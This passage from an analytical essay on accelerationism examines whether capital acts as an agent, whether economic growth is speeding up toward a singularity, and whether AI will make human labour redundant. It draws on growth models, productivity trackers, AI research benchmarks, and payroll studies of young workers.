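But the model can't serve as evidence that capital wants to grow, because one of its ten starting propositions is that agents of capital pursue accumulation. Carissimo and Korecki also acknowledge that their definition of capital is self-referential, since it explains capital through units of capital and agents of capital.

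A more serious problem is the step from what each agent pursues to what the whole pursues. Suppose two shops each earn £10,000 a month while both keep their prices high. If only one cuts its prices, it earns £12,000 and the other earns £3,000. If both cut, they earn £5,000 each. Each shop earns more by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut, and their joint earnings fall from £20,000 to £10,000. The pair does not behave like a single agent trying to accumulate, even though each shop is trying to accumulate as much as it can.

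The same reasoning weakens the paper's evidence that something like "a will of its own" arises in capital. Carissimo and Korecki point out that most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital keeps growing through environmental damage and weapons sales. This is a failure of collective control, but it can arise as the price war did, with everyone responding to everyone else and nobody, human or otherwise, wanting the outcome. They also note that capital can grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime.

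The claim that capital is an agent would have to predict something that a description of the separate people and companies does not, or it is only a metaphor. Biologists can treat a beehive as an agent partly because the colony regulates its own temperature and replaces a lost queen. Nobody has yet shown anything comparable for capital as a whole. Carissimo and Korecki propose to check their model against historical economic crises, but leave that for later work.

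### A simulation of capital and labour

In a second paper, *Does Capital Dream of Artificial Labour?*, Korecki and Carissimo (2025) turned part of this theory into an experiment. They wanted to find out what follows from the fact that people can accumulate capital but cannot save up their working hours.

The simulation had between 4 and 1,024 agents, who all started out equal, with 100 units of capital and 100 of labour. On each turn an agent committed either all its capital or all its labour to one of up to 256 production processes. Labour went back to 100 at the start of the next turn, while capital could pile up. The output of each process followed a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

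output = *C*^*β* × *L*^(1−*β*)

*C* and *L* are the capital and labour committed to the process, and *β*, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, is how much the process depends on capital. Those who supplied capital shared a fraction *β* of the output, and those who supplied labour shared the rest. Each agent kept a table of how well each choice had turned out and usually picked the best one, but occasionally picked at random. Each simulation lasted 5,000 turns, and the researchers ran every combination of settings four times.

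Processes that depended heavily on capital produced more on average and attracted a smaller proportion of agents as workers. When there were many processes to choose from, the most productive one usually had close to the highest capital intensity. Korecki and Carissimo conclude that labour follows capital because capital, unlike labour, can accumulate.

Much of this result follows from the formula alone and requires no learning. The table compares two processes, each with 100 units of labour, as the capital committed to them grows.

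| Capital | Output if *β* = 0.1 | Of which labour gets | Output if *β* = 0.9 | Of which labour gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 113 | 794 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 143 | 6,310 | 631 |

At first, workers earn far more in the labour-intensive process. Once capital has grown a hundredfold, they earn more than four times as much in the capital-intensive one, because a tenth of its very large output is more than nine-tenths of the other's small output. The researchers assumed that capital accumulates and labour does not, which made it almost inevitable that capital-intensive production would win. The contrast is less sharp in a real economy, where workers accumulate skills and machines wear out.

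The simulation also can't show capital escaping from people, because its formula gives an output of zero if nobody supplies labour, however much capital there is. This matches Marx's view and not Dmitriev's. Korecki and Carissimo discuss Land's vision of a fully automated workforce and suggest that capital may one day not need living labour, but they did not simulate this. The only agents in the simulation are the learners, who own the capital.

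Korecki and Carissimo acknowledge other limits. The simulated market buys everything at a price of 1, so demand plays no part, although they recognise that the value of capital may depend on what people want. The agents cannot spend time on friends or rest instead of production. Four runs for each combination are too few for statistical significance, and the paper has no detailed analysis of uncertainty. The paper also swaps the labels on its formulas for the extra output from a unit of capital and from a unit of labour, though the simulation pays its agents by a separate rule.

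Korecki and Carissimo's next paper, *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026), describes the data centre as part of the "labouring body" of capital. Like an organism, it takes in energy, keeps its temperature steady and replaces worn-out parts. But Korecki and Carissimo concede that it cannot reproduce without human help and has no desires. They add that "Capital does not care", because the market prices the work of machines and people in much the same way. Marx would have called this fetishism. An hour of computing and an hour of nursing can have the same price, which obscures the fact that the nurse has to pay rent and that somebody owns the computer.

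## Is technological and economic change speeding up?

Marxists and accelerationists disagree about what capital is, but both accept step 1 of the argument, that profit pays for better machines and better machines bring in profit. This alone doesn't show that growth is speeding up, because the loop can run at a steady 2% a year for centuries. Land's argument requires growth that makes later growth faster. A single number can express the difference between steady and accelerating growth.

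### Steady growth and runaway growth

Call the economy's yearly output *Y*. A simple formula for its growth is:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

The left side is the speed at which output increases. On the right, *a* sets the initial pace and *b* measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the percentage growth rate, *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, this rate stays at *a* however large the economy gets. If *b* is below zero, the rate falls as the economy gets larger, and if *b* is above zero, it rises.

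In the last case, output becomes infinite on a particular date. If output starts at 1, the solution is *Y* = 1/(1 − *abt*)^(1/*b*). The term 1 − *abt* reaches zero after 1/(*ab*) years. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, that takes 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years.

| Year | Output if *b* = −0.5 | Output if *b* = 0 | Output if *b* = 0.5 | Growth rate if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
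| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |

When *b* is 0.5, output quadruples in 50 years, then again in 25, then again in 12.5. The dates Land lists in *Meltdown* follow the same pattern, with each gap half as long as the one before.

No real economy could follow that curve to the end. If energy use rose in proportion to output from today's level, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth by year 99. Factories take time to build, and mines take longer. Well before the date in the formula, something runs short, *b* falls to zero or below, and the growth rate stops rising. Nordhaus (2017) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that limits can also recede. Computers now use about ten trillion times less energy per calculation than ENIAC, one of the first.

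Economists therefore look for very fast growth rather than infinite output. Nordhaus sets the threshold for a singularity at 20% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth "explosive" above 30%, a rate at which the world economy would double in less than three years. The economy in the example passes these thresholds in years 90 and 93.

### The historical record

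Nordhaus's figures show no runaway in the US economy as a whole. Economists often measure technical progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't account for. This growth rate rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and has been much lower since 1970, averaging 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. The slowdown gives some support to the left accelerationists' complaint about stagnation. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, one of the fastest technological runaways in history, but progress in the wider economy was slowing for most of that time.

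One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors argued in 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work an estimate that doubling the resources devoted to research in the US eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Doubling productivity therefore takes nearly nine times the resources. As long as people do the research, growth depends on finding more and more researchers, which becomes difficult once populations stop growing.

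Nordhaus also designed tests for whether runaway growth was approaching, based on a model economy with two inputs. Labour grows slowly if at all, while information capital, such as computers and software, improves rapidly. If firms can easily replace labour with computers, they keep shifting towards computers and growth accelerates. If they need both, cheaper computers eventually make little difference, because the supply of labour limits growth.

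The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is above 1, growth can keep accelerating as capital improves. Nordhaus ran the model with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improved by 10% a year. After about 70 years, the growth rate exceeded the range of his chart.

An economy approaching a singularity should show signs of it in the national accounts, and Nordhaus tested for six of them in US data up to about 2015. Four tests came out negative or ambiguous and two weakly positive, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. He published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so his results are dated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests, adds others and updates the results every month.

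| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result with data to about 2015 | Position on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, since the ratio might fall instead |
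| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus got his "century" by extending recent trends, which is a poor way to detect accelerating growth. In the worked example, growth rises from 2% to just under 2.9% in the first 30 years. A straight line through those two figures would put 20% growth another 600 years away, but the economy reaches it in another 60. So the tests are good evidence that no runaway growth was visible by 2015, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

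The Stanford researchers avoid this problem by fitting a trend to each series up to 2019 and checking only whether recent figures are higher than ordinary variation would produce. Of their twelve indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The neutral ones include output growth and productivity growth, which a runaway would by definition raise. Capital's share of income scores highly because it has continued an upward trend older than generative AI. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Their tracker may be the closest anyone has come to the measurement that Land said accelerationism needed.

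### If machines do the research

Past growth may be a poor guide if AI can replace researchers, since growth would then no longer depend on the supply of people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2018 that automated research could raise the growth rate or, under some conditions, produce a singularity. They also showed that this might not happen if some essential tasks resist automation, because those tasks would come to limit growth however productive everything else became.

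Erdil and Besiroglu set out the feedback in a simple model. Once AI can do any job, an economy can build workers in the same way that it builds lorries. Output then becomes:

*Y* = *AK*^*β*

*K* is the stock of machines, including the AI systems that do the work, *A* is the level of technology, and *β* describes how production scales with *K*. If twice as many machines make twice as many goods, *β* is 1.

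Suppose this economy doubles both its machines and its spending on research. The extra machines multiply output by 2^*β*, and the research eventually multiplies it by 2^0.32, on Bloom's estimate. If *β* is 1, output rises about 2.5-fold, which lets the economy more than double its machines and research again, so growth speeds up and *b* is above zero. If *β* is 0.6, output rises only 1.9-fold and growth slows. Growth speeds up when *β* is above 0.68, so it can do so even as ideas get harder to find, provided that machines do the research.

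*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also models an economy whose output can become infinite in a finite time. Data accumulate as the economy operates and allow machines to take over more tasks. Each additional batch of data helps less than the last, but output still becomes infinite as long as the economy keeps adding robots and data centres. Without that investment, growth eventually stops.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap a digital worker would have to be to cause explosive growth without any improvement in technology. If an economy saves a fifth of its income, the computing power and electricity to match one average American worker would have to cost no more than about $15,000. Using 2023 prices and a middling estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put the actual cost at $15,000. With an estimate of the brain ten times higher, the cost would be $150,000 and growth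 would probably not be explosive. The result is therefore very fragile, but hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

Growth can be explosive without being runaway. In one example, machines take over 90% of tasks and the remaining 10% moderately limit production. Output could then rise about a hundredfold. If that took 20 years, growth would average roughly 26% a year before returning to a more ordinary rate. In the tenth year, an observer would find it very hard to tell this from a singularity.

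Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Using such models to support step 1 is also a problem because the most dramatic results assume AI that can replace people in all or nearly all work, which step 3 is supposed to establish.

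### How fast is AI itself moving?

New computing power is relatively easy to count, and it is growing very fast, but its growth is not accelerating. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown roughly sixfold. Constant growth of 2.5-fold a year corresponds to *b* = 0 in the formula, and the fall from sixfold is a slowdown.

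Money may limit the AI buildout before physics does. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projected cost of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecommunications took during their booms. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. At that point, the companies could no longer pay for all the machines from their operations, and the loop in step 1 would depend on borrowing.

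Lenders and shareholders have to believe that the income will come. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer investors' expectations from the spending. They calculate that this spending is consistent with a possible boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This is a good example of Land's point that expected earnings affect the present. But investors in railways also had high expectations, and the expectations behind AI spending may be wrong.

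The best evidence of acceleration comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. It set eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote the code and was the same in every run, which kept differences in programming skill largely out of the scores.

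Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40, its score is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, scored 2.3, but with only eight tasks, the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

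This is a rise in the growth rate, as a positive *b* would produce. But it is a single rise, which a change in training methods could cause without any feedback. Newer models reach a given result much sooner, but the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated. It has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to real research. The tasks could be scored quickly and reliably, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half. None of the 540 model submissions they examined had a component new to the literature, but the human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not reward invention. AI can contribute to original work elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the resolution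 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

*TasteVal* also gives the models their problems, whereas a researcher has to choose them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields later published. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on specific methods. This second test probably undervalues unusual ideas, because a proposal can be good without resembling what people published.

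Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time of three months into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. In that model, improvements in AI get harder to find, which is Bloom's problem within a single industry, and the loop sustains itself only if AI systems' judgement improves fast enough to compensate. With the new doubling time, the probability of a runaway driven by better judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on eight small tasks carries over to the largest laboratories. But it does show that the chance of a runaway depends heavily on whether that doubling time lasts.

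### From one industry to the whole economy

An industry can double every few months without making economic growth speed up year after year, because each industry counts towards growth in proportion to what people spend on it. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on computing, and every year its output rises 2.5-fold while its price falls by 60%. Spending on it stays at 1%, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Computing then adds about 0.9 percentage points to economic growth every year, so the economy grows a little faster than it otherwise would, but at a steady rate.

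For the whole economy to accelerate, the fast-growing part has to take a rising share of spending. Nordhaus checked this for 89 categories of American consumer spending going back to 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share. People bought more of what became cheaper, but not enough to make up for the lower price, and spent the savings on other things.

AI investment has risen as a share of GDP, but the American economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of this paid for imported equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total effect to about 0.6%. Chips imported from Taiwan add to Taiwan's output, so the effect on the world economy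 is presumably larger than the American figure suggests.

In Furman's simulation, extra spending also pushes up interest rates, because the US economy was already at full employment with inflation above the central bank's target. Higher rates discourage other investment, such as house building. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Land lists central banking among the mechanisms that compensate for capital's growth, and it seems to be having that effect here.

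The 0.3% estimates the economic effect of *building* data centres. Furman leaves out whatever AI contributes once they are running, and he thinks any productivity gains so far are "debatable and not large". He used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy, which he acknowledges in *What If?* tends to show small responses. His estimate is therefore a good answer to the claim that the construction boom has already transformed the economy, but it can't rule out a feedback loop through automation and research.

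That loop should show up in productivity, and economists disagree about whether it has. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that one prominent economist saw the start of a "harvest phase", in which firms begin to gain from years of reorganisation. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI's effect on overall productivity is still small and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

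CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* questions the recent productivity boom because falling hours have led it, whereas the boom of the 1990s began with rising output. Output per hour goes up when people produce more, but also when they produce the same amount in fewer hours. The role of falling hours counts against a general surge in growth, but is weaker evidence against automation, which could also reduce hours.

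*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of this evidence. It divides the economy into firms that produce AI and firms that use it. Producers have a feedback loop, because AI helps them write software and develop new models, which makes the next generation of AI cheaper. Users can benefit from cheaper AI only as fast as they can retrain staff and redesign their work. Software-producing industries make up about 6% of the US economy outside farming, yet by the paper's estimate they account for over 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity.

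Step 1 is therefore well supported for the AI industry but unproven, in its runaway form, for the economy as a whole. The best test would be productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't make it. If that growth stays near its old rate for another five or ten years while AI keeps improving, the explosion is confined to the AI industry. If it keeps rising while working hours hold steady, the loop has spread. One good year would not be enough evidence, because a large one-off gain from automation would also look like acceleration at first.

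*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the exponent in the growth formula directly, by measuring how much faster capability or output improves once it has doubled. If it improves exactly twice as fast, growth is steady and *b* is zero; if it improves faster than that, *b* is above zero. A runaway also requires that limits such as electric power and computer memory don't constrain growth first. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double its output. AI capabilities double much sooner, so this method should give an answer for the AI industry long before it gives one for the economy.

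Land's version of the loop needs machines that reproduce without people, and the Stanford lab also has an indicator for this. The lab traces each dollar that people spend on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculates how much goes to the owners of capital as income and how much to workers as pay. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human labour at any stage. In July 2026, capital's share was flat or falling slightly.

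## Will human labour and thinking become redundant?

Almost every machine still takes some paid human labour to make, so Land's loop still depends on people. Step 3 of the argument is the prediction that machines will replace human labour and then human thinking. This prediction combines three claims that accelerationists usually treat as one: machines can do the work, they do it more cheaply than people, and people lose their income and influence as a result.

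None of these claims guarantees the next. A robot that folds sheets perfectly but costs $200 an hour to run will not replace hotel laundry workers. If machines took over every job in a country where all citizens owned shares in the machines, people would still have an income, though they might lose the political influence that comes from being needed. Economists argue mostly about cost. Labour is obsolete when, for practically all work, employing a person at a wage they could live on costs more than using a machine.

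### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

The classic reason to doubt that machines could make people redundant is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a computer can write 20 legal memos an hour and a lawyer can write one. The computer could also spend the hour searching for new drugs, which the lawyer can't do. Every memo the lawyer writes frees three minutes of computing for drug research. If an hour of computing costs $1,000, those three minutes are worth $50, and an employer gains by hiring the lawyer for less than $50 an hour.

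*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses opportunity cost as an answer to the fear that people will be to AI what ants are to people. However capable an AI is, an hour it spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on another, so it may still have a reason to trade with people.

The principle guarantees some wage, but not one that a person can live on. The $50 is also a ceiling, because an employer who has to pay more will use the computer. If the cost of the computing halves every year, the ceiling after *t* years is:

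wage ceiling = $50 × (½)^*t*

That makes $25 after one year and $6.25 after three, already below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. After five years it is about $1.56. The lawyer still has a comparative advantage in writing memos and can find work doing it, but can't pay the rent. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling carts after lorries arrived, but eventually their feed and stabling cost more than their work was worth, and most owners stopped keeping them.

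This could be less severe if machines make everything else cheaper too, because $1.56 would then buy more than it does now. But food and housing depend on land and energy, which data centres also need. The cost of computing may also stop halving. If companies keep finding more valuable uses for computers, they will bid up the price of computing time, and the three minutes that the lawyer saves will be worth more.

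### How a bottleneck task reverses the result

A bottleneck task is one that machines cannot do, and the rest of production is worth little without it. Suppose a contract takes ten hours of a lawyer's time at $50 an hour and costs $500. Computers become able to do nine hours of that work, but the law still requires a lawyer to spend an hour checking and signing the contract. After five years, the computing that replaces those nine hours costs about $14. If clients will pay $200 for the contract, up to $186 is left for the lawyer's hour, nearly four times the old wage, even though clients pay 60% less.

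Whether lawyers get that much depends on demand. Each of them can now finish ten times as many contracts. If the lower price attracts ten times as many clients, perhaps including small firms that used to go without a lawyer, all the lawyers stay busy. If it only doubles the number of clients, lawyers will have no work for four-fifths of their time, and competition for the remaining work will push the fee down.

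The protection also lasts only as long as the bottleneck. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) finds that in the extreme case where production needs human and machine work in fixed proportions, AI can replace people only by taking over the bottleneck itself. But a $186 fee for an hour's checking gives clients a strong reason to ask for a change in the law. If the law lets a computer sign the contract, the $1.56 ceiling applies to the last hour too.

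People may keep doing some work because customers want a person to do it. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still pay to watch human players. If people spend a tenth of their income on services they will accept only from a person, workers will receive at least a tenth of all income, however good machines become, and their pay will grow with the economy.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that many such preferences would survive. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and wonders who would insist on a human one. He also doubts that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so for weddings and football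 matches.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model bottlenecks and cheap machines together. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. Machines and people can both do tasks below a certain level of complexity, but only people can do those above it. That level rises every year. The tasks complement one another, so an economy can't make up for a shortage of one simply by doing more of another.

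In this model, labour is scarce, and earns more than machinery, as long as:

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

*K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. The right-hand side is then about 1.6, so labour is scarce. The table applies their formulas to this economy, assuming that nobody invests in more capital.

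| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 75% | 127 | 65 | 34% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Automation makes this economy richer but its workers poorer, because they crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do and their labour becomes less scarce. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, there are more than enough people for the rest. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

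Automation can also raise wages. It makes capital more profitable, so people build more machines and hire workers for the tasks those machines can't do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With Korinek and Suh's figures, if some human tasks always remain, wages keep growing in the long run as long as those tasks shrink by less than 18% a year. If they shrink faster, investment can't keep up with automation.

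Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for AGI from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that it was between five and 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
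| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, while wages stay at about 36% of their starting level. A few years of data could mislead people about the outcome. In the fifth year of the bout of automation, they would have good reason to think that Land was right, but workers would soon become scarce again.

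The results depend on what else is scarce. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which receives 10% of income. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25, because the fixed resource holds back investment. But automating research raises wages along with other incomes. Choosing to keep enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, may also raise wages. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". Slowing automation down can raise wages too, but the loss of output grows.

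The model can't show whether step 3 is true, because Korinek and Suh choose when, or whether, machines can do everything. But it does show that wages could collapse just because automation outpaces investment, without hostile machines or greedy employers.

### Restrepo's economy that would not miss us

Restrepo starts where Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios end, assuming that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power and that computing power keeps growing without limit. His main distinction is between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Science, security, and the production of energy and food are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

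He concludes that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, although comparative advantage seems to suggest that they would leave some of it to people. If only people produced food, for example, the supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew. Food would become more expensive until it paid to use computers to produce it too. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it isn't worth using computing power on, so it won't lead to rising wages.

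In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is human work measured by the computing needed to replicate it, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Computers and people used to multiply each other's contributions, but now their contributions are only added together, so total output is *A*(*Q* + *H*). Workers receive *AH*, which is a share of *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If computing power equals human work, workers receive half of all income. If computing power then grows to 99 times human work, the economy becomes 50 times larger, and workers receive 1% of its income while earning the same amount as before.

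Human labour and thinking are still a long way from becoming redundant. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If their total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as new AI computing capacity has done recently, it would overtake eight billion brains in about 12 to 17 years. Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10^54, at which human work would be a negligible fraction of the total.

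He also proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that people could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and go on producing as they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least as much as they would earn there. But the earlier economy in his proof has no computing power and depends entirely on human skill. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this result, since wages after full automation are the same as in an economy where machines can't do anything. Their workers start out earning nearly three times that much because they already have a lot of capital to work with, so people who moved to a no-AGI zone would need to take machinery with them to keep earning as much.

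Restrepo admits that his proof also fails if production depends on other finite resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks this would do limited harm, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate work gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack the right software, they may automate a whole kind of work as soon as that software is written. People whose work is automated last, like the lawyer who signs the contracts, may earn very high wages for a while and then suddenly lose them.

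Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". Land reaches a similar conclusion, but Restrepo's argument does not assume an intelligence with aims of its own. Restrepo also assumes that people still own the machines. The income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of computing power, and he suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource. Whether people lose their income therefore depends on who owns the machines as well as on what the machines can do.

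### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) presents the best-known evidence that AI may already be displacing workers. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

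There is no sign of general displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10). The shortfall was 15% in the data for July 2025, around the time the researchers published the first version of their paper. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

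Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed in response. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

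The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Before adjustments, young people's employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts this to nine points, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to eight, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjustment for graduates may remove some of AI's real effect, if AI is best at what formal education teaches. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation.

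The gap has lasted. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive monthly decline. In the October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, employment growth since the release of ChatGPT was still slowest in the most exposed occupations.

The American researchers know which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected data on its use in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after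 chatbots arrived.

They found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, even among people who used chatbots every day, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Many workers were using the tools, though. In workplaces that encouraged their use and provided both training and company chatbots, 93% of workers had tried them, 28% used them daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, but too few did so to affect the average.

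Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as in the United States. But firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their hiring of young people any more than other firms had. This is the best evidence against the idea that managers are simply buying AI subscriptions instead of hiring graduates. AI could still be reducing hiring in other ways, since a firm without chatbots may hire less if it is losing business to one that has them or expects to automate soon.

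The Danish results are also old by the standards of AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, first appeared in 2025, and the data in its 2026 revision still end in December 2024. The study covers chatbots that answered questions and drafted text, not agents that could finish a project alone. The American gap has widened since then.

### AI agents on paid remote work

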